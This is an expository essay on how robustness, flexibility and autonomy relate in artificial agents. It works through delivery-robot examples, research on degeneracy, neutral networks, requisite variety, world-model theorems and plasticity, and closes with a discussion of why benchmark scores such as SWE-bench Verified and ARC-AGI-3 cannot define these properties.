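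Chollet's wording also makes independence part of flexibility. Under his definition, the remotely operated robot could not be flexible, however many tasks it performed, because a person intervenes in all of them. It would then be pointless to investigate whether flexible systems need less help, because that would be true by definition.

Some work on industrial software makes both properties part of autonomy. Reinpold, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Comparison of Software Agents and Digital Twins*, reviewed published applications of two kinds of factory software. A digital twin is a virtual model of a machine or other asset that incoming data keep up to date. The paper defines autonomous systems as those that achieve their objectives in an uncertain environment, systematically and without external intervention. To score a system's autonomy, the researchers checked its published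 description for nine capabilities and weighted each by its complexity:

autonomy score = Σ capᵢ · nᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the weight of a capability, and capᵢ is 1 if the system has it and 0 if not. Interaction with external systems and encapsulation (keeping internal states hidden) each have a weight of 1, and timely reaction has a weight of 2. Decision-making and mobility (moving the program to another computer) each have a weight of 3. Flexibility, proactivity, adaptability and robustness each have a weight of 4, so the weights add up to 26.

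B's detour could earn it four points for flexibility, because B has several ways to reach its goal, and four for robustness, because it keeps delivering. That is 31% of the available points. This ordering reflects a real connection, since an agent with neither capability would soon need help in an uncertain environment. Reinpold and colleagues similarly describe the SAE driving levels as mainly a decreasing reliance on the driver as a fallback when something unforeseen happens.

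The paper's autonomy score mistakenly treats capabilities that help a system act alone as part of acting alone. The clockwork toy would get one point at most, for encapsulation, or about 4%, although nobody intervenes in what it does. The remotely operated robot could get eight points for flexibility and robustness even if an operator directed every task. None of the nine capabilities is a direct measure of how often a person intervenes. This is surprising, because the paper separates intelligence from autonomy on the ground that an intelligent system can still be fully controllable from outside. It then counts flexibility and robustness again in its intelligence score, with a weight of 5 for robustness. A system that becomes more robust therefore rises on both scores, and any correlation between them partly reflects how the researchers built them.

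Mayer and colleagues instead relate robustness and flexibility by level. A disturbance may change the tasks a system has to perform to reach its overarching goal. When somebody blocks the north corridor, B's goal of delivering the parcel stays the same, but its task changes from driving down the north corridor to driving down the south one. B's flexibility at the level of tasks makes it robust at the level of the goal. A low adaptation cost lets a system restore its function quickly, and the ability to perform diverse tasks lets it cope with a wider variety of disturbances.

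This is the best account of the detour, because both words apply to it without contradiction. It is also compatible with all the separating cases, whereas each of the other orderings conflicts with at least one. But it covers only active robustness, not the passive kind that B's tyres provide on a wet floor. Support can also run in the opposite direction, since B can explore a new building only if its wheels and motors work reliably on whatever floor it finds there. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in metabolism, where a stable middle step allows variety on either side. Organisms convert many different nutrients into a small set of intermediate molecules and make many different products from those.

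The ordering by level also leaves out autonomy. If a staff member radioed every detour to B, its flexible choice of route would make its deliveries just as robust, as long as we counted that person as part of the system.

### Conflict on a single level

Robustness and flexibility can conflict when they concern the same level. If many settings of a system produce the same function, an accidental change will probably leave that function intact, but for the same reason, someone who changes the settings to find a new function will probably fail. If A ignores any difference of less than half a metre between its map and what its sensors detect, a misplaced chair won't confuse it, but it also won't notice that builders have moved a wall by 40 centimetres.

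In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre (2010) reports an engineering rule of thumb that making a system more robust and more complex often makes it harder to adapt later. He sees similar trade-offs in bureaucracies and computer operating systems, though he calls the evidence anecdotal.

Evolution seems to need both robustness and flexibility, so biologists have studied the conflict between them more precisely. Mutations randomly change an organism's genotype, which is its heritable information. A mutationally robust organism keeps its phenotype, the sum of its observable traits, despite mutations, while an evolvable one can acquire new heritable traits through them. Evolvability is a kind of flexibility across generations, not within one animal's behaviour. For artificial agents, the nearest equivalent is a search through possible settings by engineers or a learning program.

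### Different parts with overlapping functions

Degeneracy is one biological answer to the conflict. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They find it at every level from genes to populations and argue that natural selection requires it and inevitably produces it.

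Whitacre adds that degenerate parts must do different things under other conditions. This separates them from redundant parts, which are in effect copies of one another. For example, cells can break down glucose through two chemical pathways. Either can substitute for the other, although their overall effects are not identical.

To show how such overlaps help, Whitacre describes agents that can each do two tasks, but only one at a time. The same idea works for a small fleet of office robots. The company has four jobs (parcels, letters, cleaning and patrol) and can buy either of two fleets:

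| | Redundant fleet | Degenerate fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | parcels, letters | parcels, letters |
| Robot 2 | parcels, letters | letters, cleaning |
| Robot 3 | cleaning, patrol | cleaning, patrol |
| Robot 4 | cleaning, patrol | patrol, parcels |

In each fleet, two robots can do each job, so both fleets have the same total number of skills. Then the company cancels the patrol and needs two robots for letters, one for parcels and one for cleaning. The redundant fleet fails because parcels and letters now need three robots and only two can do either, while one of the cleaning robots stands idle. In the degenerate fleet, robot 4 has spare capacity but cannot handle letters, so it takes over the parcels, which frees robot 1 to help robot 2 with the letters.

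Four robots' worth of work can be divided among the four jobs in 19 ways if no job needs more than two robots. The degenerate fleet can handle 15 of them and the redundant fleet nine. But if letters and cleaning each need two robots, the redundant fleet can do the work and the degenerate fleet can't, because its robot 4 can do neither job.

The fleet shows how degeneracy can increase robustness, but not how it helps a system find new functions. For that, Whitacre relies on an earlier simulation of genes and proteins. Systems with redundant proteins and systems with degenerate proteins both withstood mutations, but only the degenerate ones could reach many new phenotypes, even though the proteins' functions added up to the same total in both. He suggests that degeneracy may be a precondition of evolvability, which is a strong claim to base largely on an abstract model.

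Whitacre also explains that engineers usually prefer redundancy because cause and effect are easier to follow when each part has one predetermined function. In the degenerate fleet, a fault in robot 4's parcel software could delay the letters, and an engineer who inspected only the robots that handle letters would find nothing wrong.

### Neutral networks

Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, shows how robustness can help a search for new functions. He studied RNA, which is a chain of four kinds of unit and folds into a structure that depends on their sequence. The sequence is the genotype and the folded structure is the phenotype. Many sequences fold into the same structure, and they often form a neutral network, in which a series of single mutations can turn one sequence into another without ever changing the structure.

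A machine with three switches illustrates the principle. Each switch is either off (0) or on (1), so there are eight settings. Settings 000, 001 and 011 all produce function X, and the other five each produce a different function: 010 gives S, 100 gives P, 101 gives Q, 111 gives R and 110 gives Y. The table lists the results of flipping one switch.

| Setting | Function | Flips that keep the function | New functions one flip away |
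|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | X | 1 of 3 | P, S |
| 001 | X | 2 of 3 | Q |
| 011 | X | 1 of 3 | R, S |
| 110 | Y | 0 of 3 | P, R, S |

The conflict holds for individual settings, since the most robust one, 001, has only one new function one flip away. But it disappears when we compare whole functions. Four of the nine possible flips from X's settings preserve X, while no flip preserves Y, so X is more robust. X also gives access to more new functions, with four lying one flip away from its settings and only three from Y's. Someone can move the machine from 000 to 001 to 011 without losing X and come within one flip of P, Q, R and S along the way.

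Wagner found both patterns in RNA sequences of 30 units. Each sequence has 90 neighbours, because a mutation can replace each unit with any of three others. Among 75,000 sequences, the more robust ones had fewer distinct new structures among their neighbours, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among 25,000 structures, robustness and evolvability rose together, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of the second correlation may come from the method. Wagner could not examine whole networks, so he counted the new structures around 100 sequences from each and multiplied by the network's estimated size. Robust structures tend to have larger networks, so this multiplication tends to raise their estimated evolvability.

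His simulated populations are better evidence. He chose one common, robust structure and one rare, less robust one, and started 20 populations of 500 identical sequences for each. In every generation, each sequence underwent one mutation, and copies of surviving sequences replaced those that had lost the structure. After ten generations, the populations with the robust structure could reach an average of 2,118 different new structures through a single mutation, compared with 874 for the others. Mutations had eliminated fewer members of the populations with the robust structure, so those populations had become more varied.

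Robustness alone does not have this effect. Adding a fourth switch to the machine and connecting it to nothing raises the share of flips that preserve X from four in nine to seven in twelve, but the same four new functions remain within reach. Similarly, Whitacre describes computer simulations in which evolvability hardly changed when researchers artificially enlarged the neutral regions.

The original switches behave differently from the unconnected one because they affect one another. Flipping the middle switch changes X to S at 000 but preserves X at 001. Moving from 000 to 001 therefore leaves the machine's present function unchanged but changes the effect of a later flip. *Phenotypes can be robust and evolvable if mutations have non-local effects* makes a related point in its title, which refers to effects on the constraints a sequence must meet.

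Whether robustness speeds up adaptation also depends on how many new phenotypes mutations can reach from each genotype. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, calculated how long the best phenotype takes to appear in a population after its environment changes. If any genotype could mutate to every phenotype, more robust populations would always adapt more slowly, because they would gain nothing by moving along a neutral network. If each genotype can mutate to only some phenotypes, Draghi and colleagues found, a more robust population may adapt faster or more slowly. Syrowatka, in *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, also concludes that the relationship between robustness and adaptation varies with the mechanisms that shape the map from genotypes to phenotypes.

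*A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* objects that Wagner's argument concerns the static arrangement of genotypes and leaves out the dynamics of evolution. This objection holds for his correlations but applies less to his simulated populations, which mutated and reproduced, although selection only made them keep their old structure.

Wagner's results also show a limit to what robustness can do. He picked target structures in advance and counted how many random mutations a search needed to reach them. The robustness of the starting sequence had almost no effect on that number. The searches passed through a median of 63 other structures, so the properties of the starting point soon stopped mattering. Robustness gave access to more variety but did not shorten the search for a particular function, and a particular function is usually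 what a company wants from a robot.

The results also apply more directly to populations than to a single agent. A robot has only one configuration at a time, and the conflict remains for that configuration, but the robot can still benefit by moving between equivalent ones. If B knows three equally short routes to the mail room, it can alternate between them without slowing its deliveries. It will then pass three sets of doors instead of one, and is more likely to discover a new lift than a robot that always takes the same route.

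### Acting alone and asking for help

An agent that acts alone needs more robustness and flexibility, because nobody steps in when something goes wrong. Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, draws on work with robots in places such as underground mines and nuclear facilities. He argues that these robots need robustness, redundancy (spare capacity and back-up systems) and resourcefulness, which includes responding flexibly to change. A robot with several kinds of sensor may still find its way after one fails if its software can combine the others in a new way. It also needs to monitor its own condition and balance its own needs, such as knowing where it is, against its mission. This is a discussion paper that reports no experiments, so its claims rest on Alexis's judgement as an experienced engineer.

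How much robustness an independent agent needs depends on how much harm a failure would do and how far away help is. The clockwork toy needs very little because nothing depends on where it goes. If a delivery robot gets stuck in an office, somebody can walk over and help it, but a robot that gets stuck in a flooded mine may be lost. Needing more robustness does not make an agent more robust. If the company let A work at night in an empty building, A would be more independent but no better at dealing with blocked corridors.

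Alexis argues that robots should also detect when they cannot handle a situation, so that they can change or suspend the mission. Ideally, they would find the smallest change that makes the task feasible again. For instance, if A could not reach a desk, it could leave the parcel at reception. It can also ask for help when people are nearby.

Suppose A completes its usual 40% of deliveries in a blocked corridor without calling anyone. Engineers then improve its ability to detect trouble, and it starts calling staff in 60 of every 100 deliveries. Without help, it would have failed in 50 of these and completed the other ten. The staff complete all ten of those and 45 of the 50.

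| What happens in the blocked corridor | Calls per 100 deliveries | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A never calls | 0 | 40 |
| A calls and staff answer | 60 | 85 |
| A calls, nobody answers, and A keeps waiting | 60 | 30 |
| A calls, nobody answers, and A continues alone after five minutes | 60 | 40 |

On an ordinary day, A delivers 95 parcels out of 100. When a corridor is blocked, A delivers 55 fewer on its own but only ten fewer with help from staff. The combined system of robot and staff is therefore much more robust, but A itself is much less independent. If each call for help takes five minutes, the staff spend five hours to get 45 more parcels delivered, or nearly seven minutes per parcel.

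Asking for help also exposes the deliveries to a new disturbance, the absence of staff. If A waits for people who never come, it delivers fewer parcels than if it had never asked, because it gives up the ten it could have delivered alone. A limit on the waiting time removes this loss, so a little flexibility in how A asks for help protects its deliveries when staff are absent.

The calls can also make A less dependent on someone else, such as a supervisor whom the company would otherwise pay to watch A and look for missing parcels.

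## What a robust or flexible agent must contain

To get around a blocked corridor, robot B needs another route and a way to tell when to take it. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents must meet requirements of this kind, regardless of what they are made of or how they were trained. Each proof relies on assumptions that real agents only partly meet.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the size of an agent's repertoire. Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, applied it to complex systems in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted in 1991).

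Suppose that somebody turns robot B on its charging spot every night, so that in the morning it faces one of eight compass directions, all equally likely. B should end up facing the door, but it has only two responses, staying as it is or turning 180 degrees. If it turns whenever it faces south, south-west, west or north-west, it always ends up facing north, north-east, east or south-east. No rule leaves fewer than these four outcomes, because with two responses to eight disturbances, B must use the same response for at least four of them, and the same response from different starting directions leaves it facing different directions.

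The argument assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance. The uncertainty about the disturbance therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about the outcome and the response added together. With H for uncertainty in bits, this gives:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits

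Two bits correspond to four equally likely outcomes. Holding a single outcome takes three bits of response, which means eight different turns.

Having enough responses does not guarantee success, because B would also need a compass to choose the right turn. The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not whether they are acceptable. Two responses might therefore be enough for B's function if it could see the door from all four remaining directions.

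The assumption fails when one response produces the same outcome after several different disturbances. If the charger stood on a turntable that a spring always turned back to face the door, releasing the spring would correct all eight directions. A thermostat also needs only one response to a cold room, whatever cooled it, if the heater is strong enough. An agent can therefore manage with few responses if its body or surroundings do some of the correcting.

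In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby made the stronger claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and this response could be the same for every state. On the turntable, B's best policy is to release the spring every morning, and nobody could learn from this policy which way B had been facing.

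### Causal models for changed environments

Richens and Everitt prove a result about agents that cope with many changes in their environment. They measure performance by regret, which is the expected score of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. A distribution shift is a change in how likely different situations are. They consider shifts that an intervention on the environment could produce, such as fixing a variable at one value. A causal model consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention.

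An invented example with two variables shows why statistics alone are not enough. The lobby of B's building has an outside door that is open on half of all days. The floor is wet on 80% of the days when the door is open and on 20% of the days when it is shut. Rain may come in through the open door, or the staff may open the door to dry a wet floor. Each morning, without seeing the lobby, B chooses whether to cross it or take a back corridor. Crossing the lobby scores 1 if the floor is dry and 0 if it is wet, while the corridor always scores 0.6.

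| | The open door makes the floor wet | A wet floor makes staff open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dry floor, ordinary day | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a dry floor, door locked shut | 80% | 50% |
| Best route, ordinary day | back corridor | back corridor |
| Best route, door locked shut | lobby | back corridor |

B could watch the lobby for years and learn all the ordinary figures without learning which column was true. Yet if someone tells B that the caretaker has locked the door, B can choose well only if it has the right column, and its choice reveals which column it has.

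An observer can also work out the probability of a dry floor. Suppose the caretaker locks the door with probability q and otherwise soaks the floor. If the first column is true, the lobby has an expected score of 0.8q, so the best policy switches from the back corridor to the lobby when this reaches the back corridor's 0.6, at q = 0.75. The observer knows the scores but not the 0.8, and can find it by varying q, seeing where B switches and calculating 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. A similar test with the door wedged open gives a 20% chance of a dry floor. Since the two probabilities differ, the door must affect the floor.

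If B's regret can be as high as 0.05, B may switch anywhere between about q = 0.69 and q = 0.81. The observer's estimate then lies between 74% and 87%, so the observer can still tell that the door matters, but could miss a much weaker effect.

Richens and Everitt extend this procedure to any finite number of variables by working backwards from those that affect the score directly to their causes. If the agent has an optimal policy for every shift they consider, these policies determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the score. If the policies have some regret, they determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret while it is small. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

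The theorem has several conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, and with random mixtures of those interventions. Its decision must not affect the environment on which its score depends. An image classifier can meet this condition but a robot that moves trolleys can't, although Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove the condition. Finally, no single policy can be best in every version of the environment. With a spring-loaded turntable or tyres that grip every floor, one policy is always best, so an agent can be passively robust without any causal knowledge. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments in which a variable changes without ever affecting the best decision.

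No real agent copes with every possible intervention. Robot B copes with wet floors and blocked corridors. To do this, it might need to know something about how obstacles affect its journeys, but not how the lifts work. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to require some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. They also don't prove that agents "learn" this knowledge, despite using the word in their title. If B's designers had written down the best route for every possible shift, an observer could extract the same causal model from B, even though B had learned nothing.

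### World models for varied goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose goals vary while its environment stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities.

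A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent choices that resemble bets. Suppose an automatic door opens on 70% of B's attempts. B first turns left or right, then tries the door ten times, returning to the same spot after each attempt. It succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than k times. This goal has a depth of 21, counting the first action, the ten attempts and their ten outcomes.

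When k is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent turns right. When k is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent turns left. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 estimates the probability as 7/10. A less competent agent with δ = 0.5 may choose an option only half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 6/10 and 8/10.

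In general, if P is the true probability, the error satisfies:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door with δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.20 at a depth of 21 and 0.02 at a depth of 2,001. So even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information if its failure rate stays the same on very long goals. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the door opened on only 1% of attempts, the bound at a depth of 21 would be about 0.04, four times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of moderate length without knowing about unlikely events, some of which may be the disturbances that make it fail.

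Short-sighted agents are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach its goal with its very next action, even a perfect policy gives no useful bound on the probabilities. To choose between two doors, B would only need to know which was more likely to open, not whether their chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

They also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, though the evidence comes from a small artificial environment.

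### What kind of model this is

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations of it. But they derive the model from the agent's policy, which is its choices for every goal and history, and they acknowledge that their proof does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan. Brooks could accept the theorem and still build a robot without an explicit model, as long as its reactions together contained the same information.

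To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by other researchers on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the language model, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

The procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds at its goals, and that success can be measured. This answers the possible objection that an observer can attribute a model to anything. Richens and colleagues agree that some older theorems have this weakness, since one can find beliefs and preferences that fit even random behaviour.

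The theorem applies to what an agent knows when it receives a goal. In the example, B has to turn left or right before it tries the door, so it can't explore first. When B arrives in the new building, it may know almost nothing about the doors and still become competent after two hours of exploration. Its flexibility on arrival is its ability to acquire a model.

The two theorems also separate flexibility about goals from robustness to changes in the environment. To pursue any goal in the lobby as it is now, B needs to know how often each combination of door and floor will follow its actions, but not whether the door affects the floor. It needs to know that as well to keep performing well after somebody locks the door. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The comparison applies to agents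 that are competent across all the goals or shifts in question, so an agent that copes with one small shift may know less than one that can pursue a thousand goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the assumptions. It extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they see only in part. It also shows that perfect performance on goals with just two sub-goals is enough for the result to hold. But the problem can be set up in more than one way for a partly hidden environment, and in some cases the model cannot be recovered. If every state looks the same to the agent, for example, the best policy does not depend on the probabilities, so they cannot be inferred from it.

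The same paper points out that the goals in the original proof only require the agent to judge which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently. This makes the theorem stronger, because judging likelihoods is a modest ability. It also makes the theorem harder to apply to ordinary tests, which seldom require an agent to predict how often something will happen, such as a door opening.

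*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects to the assumption that an agent is equally competent at everything. It proposes testing one transition at a time, using short goals that the agent does very well at and whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. An engineer could then certify that B knows how the doors behave without claiming anything about the lifts. This seems closer to how real agents fail, and it lets a claim of competence state the range it covers, as a claim of robustness must.

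### Plasticity and empowerment

A model is useful only if what the agent observes can change what it does, and if what it does can change what happens. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure both kinds of influence in bits. Plasticity is the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, and empowerment is the influence of its actions on its observations. If the agent acts first at each step, then for one agent in one environment:

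plasticity = Σ I(O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁)

empowerment = Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Aᵢ and Oᵢ are the action and observation at step i. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. In the full definitions, plasticity is the highest value over a set of environments, and empowerment is the highest value over a set of possible agents.

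An agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment, and vice versa, because the agent's actions are the environment's inputs. In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, each player is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. A player with more chips can make more bets, which gives her more ways to influence her opponent.

Plasticity and empowerment also limit each other. Abel and colleagues prove that the information shared between a sequence of actions and a sequence of observations splits exactly into the part that flows from actions to observations and the part that flows from observations to actions. The total cannot exceed the information that either sequence can carry. Over 100 steps, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, plasticity and empowerment therefore total at most 100 bits, and if one reaches that limit, the other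 is zero.

Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the lever has no effect and the light changes at random. The lever's control over the light increases from room to room and is complete in the last. Suppose, to simplify, that the mouse sets the lever up or down at each step. In the last room, a mouse that sets the lever at random for 100 steps has 100 bits of empowerment and no plasticity, because the light only shows what the mouse has already done. In the first room, a mouse that always copies the last state of the light for 100 steps has no empowerment and 99 bits of plasticity, because it takes its first action before it has seen anything.

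A flexible agent can still be good at controlling things. The limit applies to flexibility and control over the same stretch of time, and Abel and colleagues suggest that agents may alternate between the two. B could let the new building influence it for two hours and then use what it has learned to make deliveries. Many agents may also be far enough below the limit to increase both.

An agent can even have good control and zero empowerment. If B has a compass and all eight turns, its starting direction determines its turn, which gives it three bits of plasticity. It always ends up facing the door, so its last observation never varies and its actions have no measured influence on that observation. B could have turned to face any of the eight directions, so its highest empowerment over all possible policies is three bits. Empowerment under B's actual policy doesn't reflect its control because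 successful regulation removes variation.

Plasticity is not the same as flexibility either, because a robot that always drives towards obstacles may be as plastic as one that avoids them. Plasticity is also zero in any fully predictable environment. If nothing in the building ever varies at random, B's past actions determine what its sensors will detect, so the sensor readings add no information, even though B would crash without them. Considering several predictable buildings still gives zero, because the definition takes the highest value for any single building. To get a higher value, one would have to treat the choice of building as random. Abel and colleagues defend the result, arguing that a predictable environment could not have turned out differently. They also suggest that measuring the influence on an agent's memory or beliefs could avoid it.

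They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By the mirror result, however, if a fixed rule determines a system's actions from its observations, the system has zero empowerment when measured on its own. A thermostat would fail this test, and so would a sophisticated robot that never chose at random. Both could pass if the calculation included other policies they might have followed, but somebody would have to decide which ones to include.

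Abel and colleagues leave practical ways to estimate the two quantities to later work. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on their definitions with a standard equation for decisions over time, which relates the best long-run result to the best next step.

### Why empowerment is not autonomy

Empowerment measures how much difference an agent's actions can make, not how autonomous the agent is. Abel and colleagues say that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because it can bring about more outcomes. Filling the tank does not make the car less dependent on its driver or give it goals of its own. Conversely, a prisoner in a bare cell can affect very little but may still act on her own convictions.

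Maximum empowerment cannot be used to detect independence. The remotely operated robot would have the same maximum if it made its own decisions, because the maximum depends on what its wheels and arms can do and is calculated over every policy the robot could follow, regardless of who chooses the actual one. Plasticity doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If the operator counts as part of the environment, a radio command is an observation like any other, so obeying an order and noticing an obstacle both increase the robot's plasticity.

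## Why a benchmark score cannot define these properties, and what can characterise them

Plasticity and empowerment are hard to estimate for a real agent, so people usually judge how robust, flexible or autonomous an agent is by its benchmark scores. These scores can be good evidence. Defining flexibility, for example, as a high score on some benchmark goes further, because it would mean that the benchmark could never mismeasure flexibility.

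A benchmark score can be wrong, so it cannot define the skill it is meant to measure. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software and automatic tests check the repairs. The audit found faulty tests, and problems that models had already seen in training. A faulty test can make a score too low by rejecting a correct repair, while earlier exposure to a problem can make it too high. These are errors only because skill at repairing software is something more than the score. To call a test faulty, the auditors needed an idea of a correct repair that did not come from the test.

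### A score comes from one context

Suppose a magazine compares delivery robots in a tidy office on an ordinary day. Robot A scores 95% and robot B 80%, so the magazine recommends A. With a blocked corridor, the scores would have been 40% and 75%, and the magazine would have recommended B. Averaging over all four conditions in the running example gives A 59% and B 73%, but this result also depends on how the conditions are weighted. Equal weights would be accurate only if a quarter of all deliveries took place when the robot had just arrived in a new building, which is true of hardly any company.

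The choice of context can be less obvious than in the example of the blocked corridor. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam in which calculators are forbidden. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's results on these questions would not predict its results on questions with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

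One model can also get very different scores in different settings. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has scored close to 100% on a set of puzzle games. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's average success rate was 22.48% on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks. The rate is low, but Astra had no training specific to those tasks and still did better than a robot control program trained for such work, which scored 19.34%. Someone who knew only one of Astra's scores would badly misjudge how well it does in the other setting.

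### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of general ability because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. In people, skill usually does indicate general ability. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, and whatever enabled her to learn chess would help her to learn other things. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the general ability of the programmers who worked out how it should play.

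Robot A scores 95% because engineers mapped its building, and they could map more. In 1,000 hours they could map 50 buildings. A would then score 95% on a benchmark of those buildings, well ahead of B, which reaches only 78% in a new building after exploring it. In a building they had not mapped, A would still deliver only 10% of its parcels when it first arrived. Adding buildings to the benchmark would not help if the engineers knew in advance which ones it included. Chollet makes the same objection to benchmarks that combine many video games or language tasks. He says they are useful but do not directly assess flexibility, because developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one.

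Intelligence tests designed for people have the same weakness when machines take them, because their designers assume that nobody has practised for them, which is hard to enforce for a machine. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in these tests. In Chollet's view, the developers of such a program solve the puzzles themselves and then write the solution as code.

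An evaluator therefore has to check whether a test situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. Chollet calls the two standards "system-centric" and "developer-aware" generalisation, and they are the same if the developers count as part of the system. A and its engineers together can cope with any building that they can map in 20 hours, including one that none of them has seen. The engineers supply nearly all of this ability, so a customer who buys A without them doesn't get it.

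An outsider can ensure that a delivery robot's test is new by choosing the building after the designers have finished. This is harder for a language model, because its training text is so large that its developers may not know what it contains. Models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues think the likely reason is contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions or close variants of them. They add that contamination tends to happen even when developers act in good faith. Researchers who keep trying to improve on one benchmark also select the methods that suit it.

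Novelty also comes in degrees. CoinRun tests agents on game levels they have never seen, but a program generates these levels in the same way as the training levels. Chollet regards success on such levels as only local generalisation, the ability to handle new examples of a known kind. Similarly, another floor of the same office tower may be new to a robot without being a new type of task.

Chollet accepts task performance as a good measure when the customer wants exactly that task done, but he objects to inferring flexibility from it. A company that will never leave its building or rearrange its corridors, for example, has no reason to care where A's skill came from.

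### When one fixed response is enough

A test can also fail to measure flexibility because it never requires any. Suppose the magazine improves its test by putting an obstacle in one of two corridors, but the testers choose the north corridor in all 20 trials. A robot that always takes the south corridor scores 100%. If the testers instead toss a coin before each trial to choose the corridor, the same robot scores about 50%. Only the second version of the test can distinguish this robot from one that looks first.

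The magazine could check for this problem by working out how well the best fixed response would do, meaning one that doesn't depend on what the agent learns about its situation during the test. If the best fixed response scores 95% and a robot scores 97%, only two points of the robot's score are evidence of flexibility, even if the robot looked carefully every time.

The organisation ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which Astra did so well, to be unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. However, the games are deterministic, so the same moves always have the same effects. A fixed list of moves would therefore win any game that always started from the same position. A player that had memorised such a list could win without adapting, so the games test flexibility only in players that haven't.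 It therefore matters that ARC Prize keeps a "Semi-Private" set apart from the public games, which anyone can play and prepare for.

ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to how much effort an agent needs to adapt. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra beat this baseline on 96.0% of levels in one set-up and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in using fewer actions. A high score is better evidence of flexibility than a count of completed games, since an agent that stumbled on the solution after thousands of moves would get little credit.

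But actions are only one of the resources used in adapting. A player can think for any length of time between moves, and that run cost $17,332. Someone who cared about money or energy might reach a different conclusion from someone who cared about the number of mistakes made while adapting.

Astra's notes contain evidence that a score leaves out. As it played, Astra made up a shorthand to record the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of its planned moves. This suggests that it was learning the rules during the game. But training on similar puzzles may still have prepared it to look for rules of a certain kind, in which case the games would be less new to it than they seem.

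### The model and its harness

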